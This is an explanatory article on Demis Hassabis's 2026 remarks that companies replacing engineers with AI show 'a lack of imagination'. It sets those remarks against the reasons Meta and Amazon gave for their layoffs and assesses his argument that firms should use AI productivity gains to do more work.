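# Demis Hassabis on AI and the Layoffs at Meta and Amazon

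## What Hassabis said in May 2026 and how it was reported

Demis Hassabis is a British AI researcher who co-founded DeepMind, now called Google DeepMind, which builds Google's AI models. In May 2026, when he was its chief executive, he told WIRED that companies looking to replace engineers with AI show "a lack of imagination". Meta and Amazon had both been cutting staff, and news summaries presented the remark as a judgment on those two companies. The summaries also said that Hassabis thinks some employers use AI as an excuse for layoffs.

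The remark is part of a larger dispute over what happens to jobs when AI makes staff more productive. Hassabis thinks a company should keep its people and attempt more. Some critics of the layoffs think AI has little to do with them and merely gives managers a respectable reason for cuts they wanted anyway. But several heads of AI companies have predicted that AI will take over much office work, and some employers say it already lets them manage with fewer people. Judging by the quotations, Hassabis made a narrower claim to WIRED than the version that circulated, and he reached no conclusion about Meta or Amazon.

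### His career and his posts

Hassabis started out in video games. He worked at Lionhead Studios, founded Elixir Studios in 1998 and directed its 2003 game *Republic: The Revolution*. PC Gamer's *If engineers are becoming three or four times more productive* recounts this history because games came up again in the WIRED interview. He helped start DeepMind in 2010 and sold it to Google in January 2014, although Mark Zuckerberg, head of what is now Meta, had offered more, according to Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading*.

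Hassabis became known outside his field for two DeepMind programs. In 2016, AlphaGo became the first program to beat a world champion at the board game Go. AlphaFold 2 followed in 2020 and, according to the short biography that accompanies Hassabis and Manyika's *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), solved the fifty-year-old problem of predicting protein structure. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for the AlphaFold work.

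Hassabis no longer runs Google DeepMind. On August 5, 2026, Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, told staff that Hassabis would become chair of the unit and chief scientist of Alphabet. Hassabis also kept his job leading Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. In Pichai and Hassabis's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026), a set of memos, Hassabis wrote that he was giving up his "day-to-day operational responsibilities" to concentrate on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the unit's chief technology officer, took over as senior vice president.

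Kavukcuoglu reports to Pichai and does not hold the title of chief executive, according to Nolan (2026) in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. Nolan described the change as formalizing a shift away from daily management. This fits Hassabis's memo, in which he wrote that the Gemini models had been in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leads "for a while". Outsiders tended to read the move as a sign of trouble because Google's next flagship model was months late and several senior researchers had left. Google did not attribute the change to delays, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle*.

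In May, Hassabis spoke as the head of a unit that employs engineers and said what he would do with them. Since August, he has advised the people who make those decisions.

### The interview and the surviving quotations

Google I/O, Google's annual developer conference, opened on May 19, 2026, one day before Meta's job cuts took effect. Hassabis spoke to WIRED before the conference, and the interview appeared around the time it opened. The quotations below come from outlets that reported on the interview, not from WIRED's own text. PC Gamer printed the most. *The AI Job Displacement Narrative Is Shifting. Employee Anxiety Isn't*, published by the business site CXM, has fewer but includes an important one. Casey Newton quoted a single sentence in Platformer's *Google's James Manyika is betting that doomers are wrong about AI* on the day the interview came out.

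The three outlets agree where their reports overlap. All three quote the "lack of imagination" sentence in the same words, and two report the remark about certainty. Only CXM reports the "ulterior motive" remark, and only PC Gamer reports the one about doing "three or four times more stuff". There is no particular reason to doubt either remark, but neither outlet includes the surrounding conversation, and the meaning of at least one of them depends on that context.

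### "With certainty"

Hassabis said he had "no idea why people are going around talking with certainty about that", but reports differ on what "that" meant. PC Gamer has him referring to the end of software development as a profession. CXM has him talking about technology leaders who predict the mass displacement of white-collar workers, which is a far bigger claim. The conversation may have moved from one to the other. In either case, he was criticizing forecasters more for their confidence than for their conclusion, and he did not say that programmers' jobs are safe.

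Hassabis gave WIRED one reason for doubting that AI can already work without people. He said "I think there's something missing" when discussing why AI had yet to produce a hit game on its own.

In an interview with Axios after his appearance at the same conference (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026), Hassabis tried to raise the alarm about how much AI will change society. He said he expected AGI around 2030, possibly in 2029, and complained that his economist friends were "still not taking this seriously enough". So within about a week he told one audience that people were too sure about job losses and another that economists were too relaxed about AI. The two positions are compatible, since someone can expect an upheaval and still think nobody knows how it will affect employment. But a reader who saw only the first would mistake him for a general skeptic about AI.

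### "An ulterior motive"

Hassabis then suggested a possible motive for such confident predictions. There may be, he said, "an ulterior motive for putting those messages out – raising money or whatever." CXM applies this remark to the technology leaders who forecast mass job losses. The wording supports that reading, because "those messages" refers to public statements about the future. The phrase does not cover layoffs themselves, although it might cover announcements of them.

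He named nobody in the words quoted. CXM's own examples of bold forecasters include Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of Microsoft AI, who told the Financial Times in February 2026 that most white-collar work would be fully automated within 12 to 18 months. Another is Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who had warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs.

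Hassabis's suggestion that people may be talking up AI to raise money is convenient for Google because it applies mostly to Google's competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of its main rivals, were both preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, while Google has highly profitable older products to help pay for its AI. Hassabis may be right, but "or whatever" sounds like a passing guess, and the reports contain no evidence for his suggestion.

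The same CXM article also reports that Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had both already softened their warnings about jobs, and that some commentators attributed the change to the coming share sales. If a company's need for money can explain alarming and reassuring forecasts equally well, it is a weak explanation for either.

### "A lack of imagination"

In a widely reported remark, Hassabis said of companies looking to replace engineers with AI that "it's a lack of imagination", and added "a lack of understanding of what's really going to happen". PC Gamer and Platformer both describe the remark as aimed at employers who replace engineers, or software developers, with AI tools. Newton paraphrases him more cautiously, writing only that Hassabis warned this "may be a mistake".

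CXM reports a broader criticism. It says Hassabis called the whole wave of AI-related job cuts across the technology industry "misguided". CXM quotes only that word, not the sentence it came from, and neither of the other outlets prints it, so it is weak evidence that he was condemning layoffs in general. Technology companies also employ recruiters, salespeople, lawyers and managers, and his quoted words do not cover them.

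The second half of the remark is a little inconsistent with his complaint about certainty, because accusing companies of failing to understand what is "really going to happen" implies that somebody does understand it. The most charitable reading is that a company that dismisses its engineers now is risking a lot on a forecast that might be wrong, and that it will have trouble getting them back. That worry is reasonable, though Hassabis did not state it in the sentences that the three outlets quote.

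### "Three or four times more stuff"

"If engineers are becoming three or four times more productive," Hassabis said, then Google and DeepMind would instead simply want to do "three or four times more stuff". He said he had "a million ideas", from drug discovery to game design, and would love to have "some free engineers" to work on them, presumably meaning engineers with time to spare. He has worked in both fields, at Isomorphic Labs and at his old game studios.

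Hassabis said "three or four times" in a sentence that begins with "if", and he offered no data with it, but some readers have taken it as a measurement. He was more definite with Axios, though less specific about the amount, saying that coding agents "are making engineers much more productive". A coding agent is an AI system that an engineer gives a task, such as adding a feature to a program. With little supervision, it edits the files, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, told Platformer that the company's developers now manage agents and spend less time fixing bugs.

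Hassabis made this remark "from DeepMind and Google's point of view", but he ran one unit of Google and did not set staffing for the whole company. His words are best read as what he would like to do with more productive engineers. They do not commit anyone to a level of hiring, least of all his successor.

### From the interview to the popular version

The news site NewsBytes reported the interview differently. It says Hassabis accused companies of using AI as an excuse for job cuts, and it names Meta and Amazon. The accounts in PC Gamer and CXM and Newton's short report of the interview mention neither company.

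An AI-attributed layoff is a job cut for which the employer names AI as a reason, whether or not AI caused it. AI washing means presenting job cuts made for other reasons as the result of AI. Outsiders can identify an AI-attributed layoff from the employer's statement, but AI washing is much harder to establish because they would have to know why the employer really made the cut.

The software company Salesforce made AI-attributed layoffs when it cut nearly 1,000 jobs and attributed the cuts to automation by AI, according to CXM. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, has accused other companies of AI washing, arguing that too many business leaders wrongly blame AI for decisions that came from financial pressure, over-expansion or bad strategy.

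The popular version is right that Hassabis criticized companies that replace engineers with AI and said they lack imagination. But people who wrote about him inferred that his criticism applied to Meta and Amazon. That inference may be fair, but only if those companies dismissed engineers because AI could do their work, and the interview is not enough to establish that.

The quoted parts of the interview do not support the claim about excuses. The claim appears to combine the "ulterior motive" that Hassabis ascribed to people who make predictions with the "lack of imagination" that he ascribed to companies that replace staff. Accusing a company of lacking imagination also assumes that it really is replacing engineers with AI and should find something better for them to do. That is inconsistent with accusing it of using AI as an excuse for the same layoff, which assumes that it is not replacing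 them with AI.

Hassabis came closer to the second complaint on another occasion. IBTimes UK's *Think AI Is Taking Your Job?* reports that at a Google I/O event he dismissed the idea that AI is the main cause of tech industry layoffs. He argued that companies that blame AI for cuts are often reacting to what their competitors have done, which he called "imitative behaviour" and "super worrying". Only those phrases are direct quotations, and the sentence mentioning Oracle, Meta and Amazon is the outlet's. If the paraphrase is accurate, he was describing a form of AI washing, since the real reason for such a cut would be what a rival had done. This is a milder accusation than deceit, because managers who copy a rival may sincerely believe that they need fewer staff because of AI.

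In the same article, Peter Cappelli, a professor at the Wharton business school, suggested another reason for job cuts, which is that many organizations use layoffs to free up resources for data centers or to relieve financial pressure. Large technology companies now put most of their capital expenditure, meaning spending on long-lived assets, into data centers and the chips inside them. Cappelli's suggestion makes it harder to give a yes-or-no answer about whether AI caused a layoff. A company that dismisses a thousand people to help pay for data centers has, in a sense, cut those jobs because of AI, even if no AI system can do any of the work. It would be honest to tell the staff that it needs the money for AI, but claiming that AI now does their jobs would be AI washing.

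## The job cuts at Meta and Amazon and the reasons the companies gave

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave its staff a reason much like the one Cappelli suggested. In April 2026 its head of personnel, Janelle Gale, wrote that the company was cutting jobs partly to offset its other investments, which reporters took to mean its spending on AI. Amazon's managers mostly blamed bureaucracy, although their chief executive, Andy Jassy, had predicted four months before the first big cut that AI would shrink the company's office staff. Neither company said that AI was already doing the work of the people it dismissed, but internal plans that later reached the press suggest that Meta was counting on AI to do much of it.

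### Meta's cuts

Meta ended 2025 with 78,865 employees, 6% more than a year before, according to The Next Web's *Meta is cutting 8,000 jobs to pay for AI* (2026). It had cut 11,000 jobs in November 2022, 10,000 in March 2023 and 3,600 in January 2025, but its total was rising again because it hired heavily through 2024 and 2025.

Meta's first two rounds of job cuts in 2026 were small. In January, it cut more than 1,000 jobs at Reality Labs, its virtual-reality division, or about a tenth of the division, and closed several game studios. These cuts seem to have more to do with a retreat from virtual reality than with AI. The Next Web reports that Meta cut about 700 more jobs in March across at least five units, including recruiting, sales and Facebook. *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff* (Ruwitch, 2026) dates this round to April and connects it only with Reality Labs, where Meta said it was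 "right-sizing" its investment. The Miami Herald also gives March and lists several departments, so The Next Web's account is probably right.

Gale announced the large round in a memo on April 23. Bloomberg's *Meta Tells Staff It Will Cut 10% of Jobs* (2026) reported the same day that Meta would lay off about 8,000 people, or 10% of its staff, on May 20 and would not hire for 6,000 jobs it had planned to fill. Gale told staff early because the details had already leaked, and she admitted that the news "puts everyone in an uneasy state".

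The Next Web adds the two numbers and calls the result an effective reduction of 14,000 positions. That is misleading as a count of job losses, since nobody held the 6,000 vacant posts. The vacancies still matter to the wider dispute, because Meta closed them after apparently changing its mind within months about how many people it would need.

On May 18, two days before the dismissals, Gale sent a second memo saying that Meta was moving 7,000 employees into new groups working on AI products such as agents and apps, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts* (2026). The transfers involved nearly as many people as the dismissals, and Reuters' *Meta CEO tells employees he does not expect more company-wide layoffs* (2026) reports that together they affected about 20% of the workforce.

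Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Meta laid off 10% of its workforce*, estimates from the December headcount that the layoffs left Meta with about 71,000 employees. The figure is rough because it does not account for earlier cuts in 2026 or anyone hired since December.

The Next Web wrote in April that Meta was planning another round of cuts for the second half of the year, and Reuters reported the same. But on the day of the layoffs Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told staff, "we do not expect other company-wide layoffs this year". Employees replied by quoting the words "company-wide" and "expect" back at him. He repeated the assurance in June but said he did not want to overpromise. Meta does not seem to have carried out a second company-wide round by early December.

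### Amazon's cuts

Amazon employs about 1.55 million people. Most work in warehouses, and about 350,000 have corporate jobs. Its large layoffs fell on the corporate staff, so the same cut can look small or large depending on whether it is compared with all employees or only the corporate ones.

The first large round came on October 28, 2025, when Beth Galetti, the senior vice president in charge of personnel, told staff that Amazon would eliminate about 14,000 corporate roles. On January 28, 2026, she announced about 16,000 more. Galetti said the January cuts were part of the same reorganization, which some teams had not finished in October. The January cuts affected the cloud-computing, retail, human resources and media units, according to Dabo (2026).

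The two rounds total about 30,000 roles, the largest workforce reduction in Amazon's history (Soper and Bishop, 2026, *Amazon confirms 16,000 more corporate job cuts*) and slightly more than the 27,000 corporate jobs it cut in late 2022 and early 2023. The cuts amount to about 9% of corporate staff, by the calculation in CRN's *Amazon Layoffs*, but only about 2% of all Amazon employees. The number of people who left is probably somewhat lower, because Amazon gave most of those affected 90 days to look for another job inside the company and kept hiring in areas it considered strategic.

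In January, Galetti also anticipated the question of whether Amazon would now announce broad cuts every few months. "That's not our plan," she wrote. Amazon has not announced another round on that scale, but it has cut jobs repeatedly since then:

- In July 2026, Amazon confirmed cuts in its own artificial general intelligence unit, without saying how many, according to KIRO 7's *Amazon announces layoffs in artificial general intelligence group* (2026).
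- In August it laid off 121 people in Washington state. As Schlosser (2026), in *Amazon lays off 121 workers across corporate and fulfillment jobs in Washington*, reported, 49 of them worked in one building in Bellevue, and they ranged from entry-level software engineers to a vice president in the legal department.
- In October it cut hundreds of jobs in its retail division during one of its big sales, which ran on October 6 and 7. The cuts reached customer service, the teams that support outside sellers, and retail engineering, according to Bishop (2026), in *Amazon confirms job cuts impacting hundreds of employees in retail unit*.
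- On December 1 it cut hundreds more, mostly in retail, e-commerce and human resources. A spokesperson described this to KIRO 7, in *Amazon lays off hundreds of corporate employees* (2026), as a "relatively small number of roles".

Amazon has not published a total for its December job cuts. EconoTimes' *Amazon Confirms Corporate Job Cuts During AWS re:Invent* (2026) reports that Reuters' source put the number below 1,000, while the Seattle news site GeekWire put it at a few hundred. The books, Kindle and Amazon Business teams were among those affected, according to the same article. The 95 job cuts in Washington state listed in a notice made public in early November were part of the retail cuts that Amazon had already announced, not a further round, as Bishop (2026) established in *Filing*.

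Each of these later rounds was far smaller than January's, so Galetti's statement about *broad* reductions still holds. But it probably reassured few people at Amazon, because cuts in July, August, October and December would have looked to employees much like the rhythm she said was not planned.

### Three ways a layoff can be about AI

The claim that a company "blamed AI" for a layoff can mean at least three things, and each requires different evidence to check.

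One is *replacement*, where an AI system does enough of the work that the company needs fewer people. Hassabis was criticizing this when he spoke of companies that replace engineers. The claim is true only if AI has taken over work that people used to do, or will very soon.

Another is *cost*, the case Cappelli described. The company saves money on staff to spend more on AI, whether or not AI can do any of their work.

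The third is *reorganization*. Managers conclude that AI has changed how the company should be organized. They may want smaller teams, fewer managers or more people on AI products, or they may think that competitors now move faster. This is the vaguest of the three and the hardest to refute, because almost any restructuring since 2023 could be described this way.

Replacement and reorganization can overlap. Suppose a company cuts a team from ten people to four, and the four use coding agents to produce as much as the ten did. AI has replaced the labor of six people, even though no single job has gone to a machine. If the company instead cuts the team because it wants quicker decisions and is willing to accept less output, it has only reorganized. So when an employer talks about "smaller teams", it matters whether it expects the same amount of work from them, and why.

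The table applies this division to the main statements from the two companies.

| Date | Who | Reason given | Sense in which it concerns AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 17, 2025 | Jassy, Amazon | Efficiency gains from AI will reduce corporate staff over the next few years | Replacement, as a forecast |
| October 28, 2025 | Galetti, Amazon | Fewer layers, money for the "biggest bets", and a need to be lean because AI speeds everything up | Reorganization |
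| October 30, 2025 | Jassy, Amazon | Culture, and the layers left by fast growth | Denies replacement and cost |
| January 28, 2026 | Galetti, Amazon | Layers, ownership and bureaucracy | None |
| April 23, 2026 | Gale, Meta | Efficiency, and offsetting other investments | Cost |
| May 18, 2026 | Gale, Meta | A flatter structure with smaller teams | Reorganization |
| May 20, 2026 | Zuckerberg, Meta | AI is decisive and success is not guaranteed | Reorganization |
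| June 12, 2026 | Zuckerberg, Meta | New AI roles made it possible to shrink teams | Reorganization, close to replacement |
| December 2, 2026 | Amazon spokesperson | A structure better suited to the company's priorities | None |

### Meta's statements

Gale's April memo is the plainest statement from either company that layoffs would help pay for other spending. She gave two reasons for the layoffs, greater efficiency and the need to "offset the other investments we're making", and called this "not an easy tradeoff". The sentence doesn't mention AI, but Bloomberg and Ruwitch both connected it with AI spending, and it is hard to see what else she could have meant. Meta's capital expenditure was $72.2 billion in 2025. In January 2026 it forecast up to $135 billion for the year, and in late April it raised the range to between $125 billion and $145 billion. The pay of 8,000 people could cover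 only a small part of such an increase, but the saving could still have been a real motive.

Meta's legal costs, which Ruwitch also mentions, are unlikely to explain the job cuts. The largest penalty he cites, in a New Mexico child safety case, could reach $375 million, well under 1% of the planned capital expenditure.

Meta had plenty of money. Its revenue for the first quarter of 2026 was $56.3 billion, up 33% on the year before, and its net income was $26.7 billion. Gale's explanation is more informative than the usual appeal to hard times because it means that Meta's managers chose to spend money on the data centers rather than the staff.

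In her second memo, in May, Gale gave a different kind of reason, a reorganization. The new structure would be "flatter", with "smaller teams", and she wrote that "we believe this will make us more productive and make the work more rewarding". The Next Web describes Meta sorting people into AI-focused "pods" and inventing job titles such as "AI builder" and "AI pod lead". Gale might also have believed that AI would let the smaller teams do as much as the old ones, but she does not say so in the passages Bloomberg quotes.

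In his May 20 memo, Zuckerberg defended the layoffs on competitive grounds. He wrote that AI is "the most consequential technology of our lifetimes", that the companies that lead in it "will define the next generation", and that "success isn't a given". He added that employees liked having greater ownership of their work and less bureaucracy. These reasons do not include AI taking over anyone's job. They also do not explain why 8,000 fewer people would give Meta a better chance of winning, unless the reader adds Gale's argument about money or assumes that large teams are slow.

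Quiroz-Gutierrez contrasts this memo with the one Zuckerberg wrote for the 2022 layoffs, in which he told staff, "I got this wrong, and I take responsibility for that." In 2026 he pointed to a change in the world instead of his own mistake, which is much more comfortable for a chief executive to write. That is a reason to be a little wary of his explanation, though the change was real enough.

The best evidence that Meta was thinking about replacing employees with AI is an internal plan. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, a newsletter about the software industry, summarizes and quotes a Reuters investigation based on a planning document and three people familiar with the project. Under the plan, small groups of highly skilled employees would supervise AI "virtual workers". Many existing teams would shrink by 60% through layoffs and transfers, in one wave in May and another in November.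 The plan was based on the assumption that with AI the smaller teams would work as well as the old ones had.

That assumption is replacement in the full sense, planned on a very large scale. Meta's personnel department expected to lay off a larger share of staff than in 2022 and 2023, when about a quarter of employees lost their jobs. The newsletter's writer guessed that the total would have been 30% to 40% of the company.

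According to Reuters, Zuckerberg scaled back the planned layoffs on the night of May 19, hours before the first wave. Gale had announced the 10% figure four weeks earlier, so he presumably dropped the second wave. That would explain why he ruled out further company-wide layoffs that year in his memo the next morning, although Reuters had been reporting that more were coming.

The plan shows only what Meta's managers hoped AI could do, and Zuckerberg's retreat suggests that he had doubts, perhaps about the technology or about the effect on the people who stayed. The Next Web reports that Meta had also begun installing software on its US employees' computers to record keystrokes, mouse movements and screenshots for training AI agents, and that staff could not opt out on their work laptops. Meta would have less need to record employees' work if its agents could already do it well.

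Zuckerberg came closest to discussing this with staff in a later memo, which Reuters' *Zuckerberg says Meta made ‘mistakes’ in AI workforce shift* (2026) reported on June 12. He wrote that "we've made mistakes and will almost certainly make more". He said that creating new AI roles had let Meta "shrink the size of teams", because "we could transfer some people back" if it had gone too far somewhere.

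By this account, Meta reduced teams without knowing whether the smaller ones could cope, and it treated the 7,000 transferred employees as a reserve in case they could not. The 8,000 people who had lost their jobs were not part of that reserve. Meta was already revising other parts of the plan. Zuckerberg promised to look for new roles for employees who had been reassigned to train AI models, and to cut back on giving managers very large teams, a structure that had proved a bit too flat within a month. The new Applied AI Engineering unit reportedly had as many as 50 employees per manager.

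### Amazon's statements

Amazon's clearest statement about AI replacing workers came before the layoffs, in a memo Jassy sent to employees on June 17, 2025. He wrote that generative AI and agents would leave the company needing fewer people for some of its current work and "more people doing other types of jobs". He admitted that the net effect was hard to know, but he expected that over the next few years it would "reduce our total corporate workforce as we get efficiency gains". Soon afterwards, according to Fortune (2025), he told CNBC's Jim Cramer in an interview that fewer people would do the jobs that AI "actually starts to automate", while AI would make other work more interesting.

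When Amazon announced 14,000 job cuts four months later, many people assumed the forecast was coming true. Galetti's letter, which Amazon published, encouraged this a little, though most of it was about management. She described the cuts as a continuation of an effort Jassy had begun the year before to remove layers and bureaucracy, and said Amazon was "shifting resources" towards its "biggest bets". To explain why a company that was doing well would cut jobs, she wrote that AI is "the most transformative technology we've seen since the Internet", that it lets companies innovate much faster, and that Amazon therefore needed to be "organized more leanly".

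Galetti argued for reorganization, giving AI as a reason to move quickly and speed as a reason to have fewer layers. She did not write that AI would do the work of the 14,000 employees. CRN's headline, *Amazon Confirms 14,000 Layoffs; Says 'AI' Innovation Reason For 'Reducing Roles'*, is not false, but it puts AI and the layoffs so close together that a hurried reader would think AI was replacing the workers.

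Jassy contradicted that reading two days later, on Amazon's quarterly earnings call. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *CEO Andy Jassy says Amazon’s 14,000 layoffs weren’t about cutting costs*, quotes him saying that the announcement was "not really financially driven" and "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least". He said the reason was "culture".

Jassy explained the cultural problem in terms of Amazon's structure. He argued that a company that grows as fast as Amazon did ends up with many more people and layers of management, which weakens the authority of those who do the actual work. He said they should be able to make most decisions themselves, especially those that are easy to reverse. Quiroz-Gutierrez paraphrases him as describing "a mismatched cultural fit", but Jassy did not mean that the people who lost their jobs had the wrong attitude.

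The article supports Jassy's point by citing Amazon's growth from 798,000 employees at the end of 2019 to about 1.55 million. Most of those employees work in warehouses, however, so the totals are a poor guide to how many layers of management its offices have. A count of managers or corporate employees over the same years would make his explanation easier to check. The explanation is still plausible, because Amazon had started complaining about its own bureaucracy well before October.

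Jassy denied that the cuts were meant to replace workers with AI or to save money. But on the same call he said, much as Galetti had, that the "technological transformation" under way made it important to be lean, flat and fast, so his denial does not rule out technology as a reason to reorganize. His statement that the cuts were not financially driven is also somewhat at odds with Galetti's remark about moving resources to bigger bets. A company that moves resources from some teams to others is making a kind of financial decision, even if it is not trying to lower its total spending. Galetti did not name AI as one of the bets, but Amazon was spending billions of dollars a year on data centers and AI products.

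The June forecast and the October denial are compatible if Jassy thought that AI would reduce the workforce later but had not yet done so, and the words "not right now at least" fit that reading well. Another possibility is that Amazon played down the role of AI because telling 350,000 office workers that software has begun to replace them is bad for morale. A company that wants to impress investors has a reason to do the opposite. We cannot tell from Jassy's words alone which explanation is right.

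In the letter Amazon (2026) published in January 2026, Galetti no longer mentioned AI. She wrote of "reducing layers, increasing ownership, and removing bureaucracy", and the closest she came to mentioning AI was a remark that the world is "changing faster than ever". In December, company spokesperson Brad Glasser said only that "this structure will better enable us to deliver on our priorities". EconoTimes notes that Amazon has not said that AI directly caused the December cuts.

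### Whether the companies "blamed AI"

Many news reports made the connection with AI themselves. When Amazon announced the January cuts, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Amazon cuts about 16,000 corporate jobs in the latest round of layoffs* (2026) said near the top that the company had said it planned to use generative AI to replace corporate workers. That is a fair, if blunt, summary of Jassy's memo from the previous June, but in a report on new layoffs it reads as the reason for them, and Amazon had not given that reason. In April, The Next Web went further and wrote that "every major company cites AI restructuring as the primary driver" of its job cuts, although Amazon had cut 16,000 jobs less than three months earlier without citing AI.

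Meta's May layoffs count as AI-attributed, since Zuckerberg named AI when he defended them and Gale had already pointed to investments that were mostly in AI. But the reasons the two gave in public were cost and reorganization. Amazon's October cuts are a borderline case because Galetti cited AI as a reason to be lean, but Jassy then denied that AI drove the cuts. Amazon did not attribute its January and December cuts to AI.

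Amazon's January cuts cannot have been AI washing, whatever the company's real motives were, because it did not mention AI. If Amazon misled anyone about that round, it would have done so by hiding AI's part in the cuts. Meta is more open to the charge, but a critic would have to show that the money was not going into AI or that the talk of reorganization was a pretext. Showing that AI could not yet do the work would not be enough.

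Hassabis's complaint about a lack of imagination fits the official explanations badly, because neither Meta nor Amazon publicly said it was replacing engineers with AI. The complaint fits Jassy's June 2025 forecast better, though Jassy was writing about corporate staff in general and also expected to need more people in other jobs. It fits Meta's plan to shrink teams by 60% best. But Hassabis can hardly have been responding to the full Reuters account of that plan, because it describes Zuckerberg changing his mind on the night of May 19, after Hassabis gave his interview.

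## Hassabis's argument that companies should use the gains to do more

Hassabis's remarks to WIRED contain a general argument about what an employer should do when AI makes its engineers more productive. He never set it out formally, but in steps it runs roughly like this:

1. AI makes engineers several times more productive.
2. A company has more worthwhile projects than people to work on them.
3. The time that AI frees is therefore worth more if engineers spend it on those projects than if the company saves their wages.
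4. So a company that cuts its engineers is making a mistake.

The argument depends mostly on its third step. To illustrate it, suppose a company employs 90 engineers and AI makes each of them three times as productive. The company could dismiss 60 of them and get the same output as before from the remaining 30. Or it could keep everyone, and the other 60 would do as much extra work as 180 engineers could have done without AI. Leaving aside the price of the AI tools, the company should keep the 60 if their work is worth more than their salaries.

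Hassabis's argument holds even if the new projects are less valuable than the old ones. Work that used to cost three salaries now costs one, so ideas that managers once rejected as too expensive are worth reconsidering. The argument even implies that some companies should hire. But it fails if a company has no more ideas worth pursuing at the lower cost, or if something other than a shortage of engineers is holding up its projects.

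In Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026), Hassabis explained that Google merged its two AI research groups into the unit he leads partly because even Google did not have enough computing power for two frontier projects. An engineer with spare time at such a company may have to wait for chips. Meta's managers could agree that they have plenty of good projects and still choose to spend on data centers rather than staff. Hassabis compared the value of new projects with the wages saved, so his argument doesn't really answer them.

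### Drug discovery and game design

Drug discovery is a much stronger example than game design, the other one Hassabis gave. He told Fortune that bringing a drug to market takes ten years on average and costs billions of dollars, and that only about 10% of attempts succeed. Isomorphic Labs uses computers to search for promising compounds and laboratory work mainly to check the results. It had about 17 drug programs in early 2026, and Hassabis wanted hundreds.

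He went further in a conversation at Stanford during the week of Google I/O (transcript in McDowell, 2026). If Isomorphic could cut the cost of finding a drug from billions of dollars to tens of millions, he said, it could also look for treatments for diseases of poor countries without needing a return. This is the strongest form of his argument, because a lower cost would make a previously hopeless project worth attempting. However, extra engineers would speed up only part of the process, because Isomorphic would still have to test its drugs on people.

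The case is weaker for game design. If AI still can't make a hit game on its own, there is work left for human designers. A studio with faster engineers could also attempt more games, but people may not have time to play them.

### If AI can do the new projects too

The argument assumes that the new projects need engineers. A Google demonstration at the conference where Hassabis was speaking gave people reason to doubt that. Semafor reports that Google's coding product, Antigravity 2.0, built a computer operating system on its own for less than $1,000, a job that Semafor says would once have taken teams of engineers months.

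A demonstration like this leaves out a lot, including who chose the project and who would maintain the result. But it shows why having more projects isn't enough to protect jobs. If AI can do the extra projects as cheaply as the existing ones, a company can do three or four times more while employing fewer engineers. Hassabis's argument also depends on people remaining necessary for some part of the work, such as choosing what to build or judging whether it is any good.

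Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, described how that could happen in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. If AI does nine of the ten tasks in a job, the worker can concentrate on the tenth and become more productive. Imas said the employer may then hire if the product gets cheaper and customers buy enough more of it.

Phil Trammell, an economist at the research organization Epoch, pointed out in the same conversation that this argument can reverse. Once AI does the other nine tasks faster or better than any person could, the human doing the tenth may lower the quality of the whole product or slow its production. The employer would then have a reason to remove the last person even if there was plenty of work to do.

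Hassabis's own forecasts make this a near-term worry. At Stanford he again put AGI at about 2030, give or take a year, and in his August memo, quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), he called it "close at hand". Others dispute how near it is, as Kahn (2026) reported in January in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*. But AGI in Hassabis's sense would presumably have a good engineer's abilities.

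He nevertheless told the Stanford students that AI would leave them almost "super powered" for at least the next ten years, and that it was "hard to predict beyond that". Ten years from May 2026 is well past 2030, and he didn't explain how the two forecasts fit together. He may think people will still direct AGI as a tool, since he said in the same talk that the first such systems should be built as tools, or he may expect companies to take years to adapt.

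His advice therefore looks strongest for the next few years, while engineers working with AI can do more than either could alone. Following it also lets a company keep people who know its systems, which is useful if AGI arrives late. But someone who expects AGI by 2030 can't offer "do more" as a lasting reason to keep engineers without explaining what those engineers will do that AI cannot.

### What else he has said about jobs

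Hassabis has been fairly relaxed about employment for some time. In June 2025, a week after Amodei warned about entry-level office jobs, CNN interviewed Hassabis at a festival in London. Eadicicco and Stewart reported in *Google's DeepMind CEO has two worries when it comes to AI* that he was more concerned about bad actors misusing powerful AI, and developers lacking the safeguards to control it, than about job losses. He said that new and even better jobs usually replace the lost ones, then added, "We'll see if that happens this time."

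In the same month, Fortune (2025) reported his prediction of a "golden era" in which AI would help people colonize the galaxy. The CNN interview is more useful because he admitted in it that society would have to find a way to distribute the extra output, which job creation alone might not do.

History partly supports his "usually." Imas told Patel that the economist David Ricardo, writing in the early nineteenth century, foresaw that machines would take over the jobs of his day and feared mass unemployment. Machines did take over those jobs, but people spent their savings on other things and new work appeared. The new jobs may well be no better for the people who need them, though. Imas also cited American telephone operators, who lost their jobs to automation between 1920 and 1940 and found other work that generally paid less.

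By 2026 Hassabis was talking more about disruption. On a panel with Amodei at Davos in January, he said he expected AI to start affecting entry-level jobs and internships that year. At Stanford he said the public was right to be concerned, and he described AI as having ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed. He still advised students to study computer science and mathematics, because people who understand the tools will get more out of them. He said expert programmers could take on projects a hundred times larger, a much bigger multiple than the earlier "three or four times".

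The Stanford transcript also supports reading his "ulterior motive" remark as a comment on forecasters. He complained there that some of his "peers" were "way too certain" about AI, and suggested that some of the messaging might be meant to raise money. He was answering a question about why the public distrusts AI, not about layoffs.

Hassabis also told the students that because individuals will be able to do so much more, the future might hold more small, entrepreneurial ventures "rather than big companies", though he added that he didn't know. If he is right, his advice to employers is harder to apply, because some engineers will leave large companies however imaginative their managers are.

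### The remark about copycat layoffs

IBTimes UK was probably wrong to report in June 2026 that Hassabis called copycat layoffs "imitative behaviour" and "super worrying". Imas said "super worrying" in the interview with Patel.

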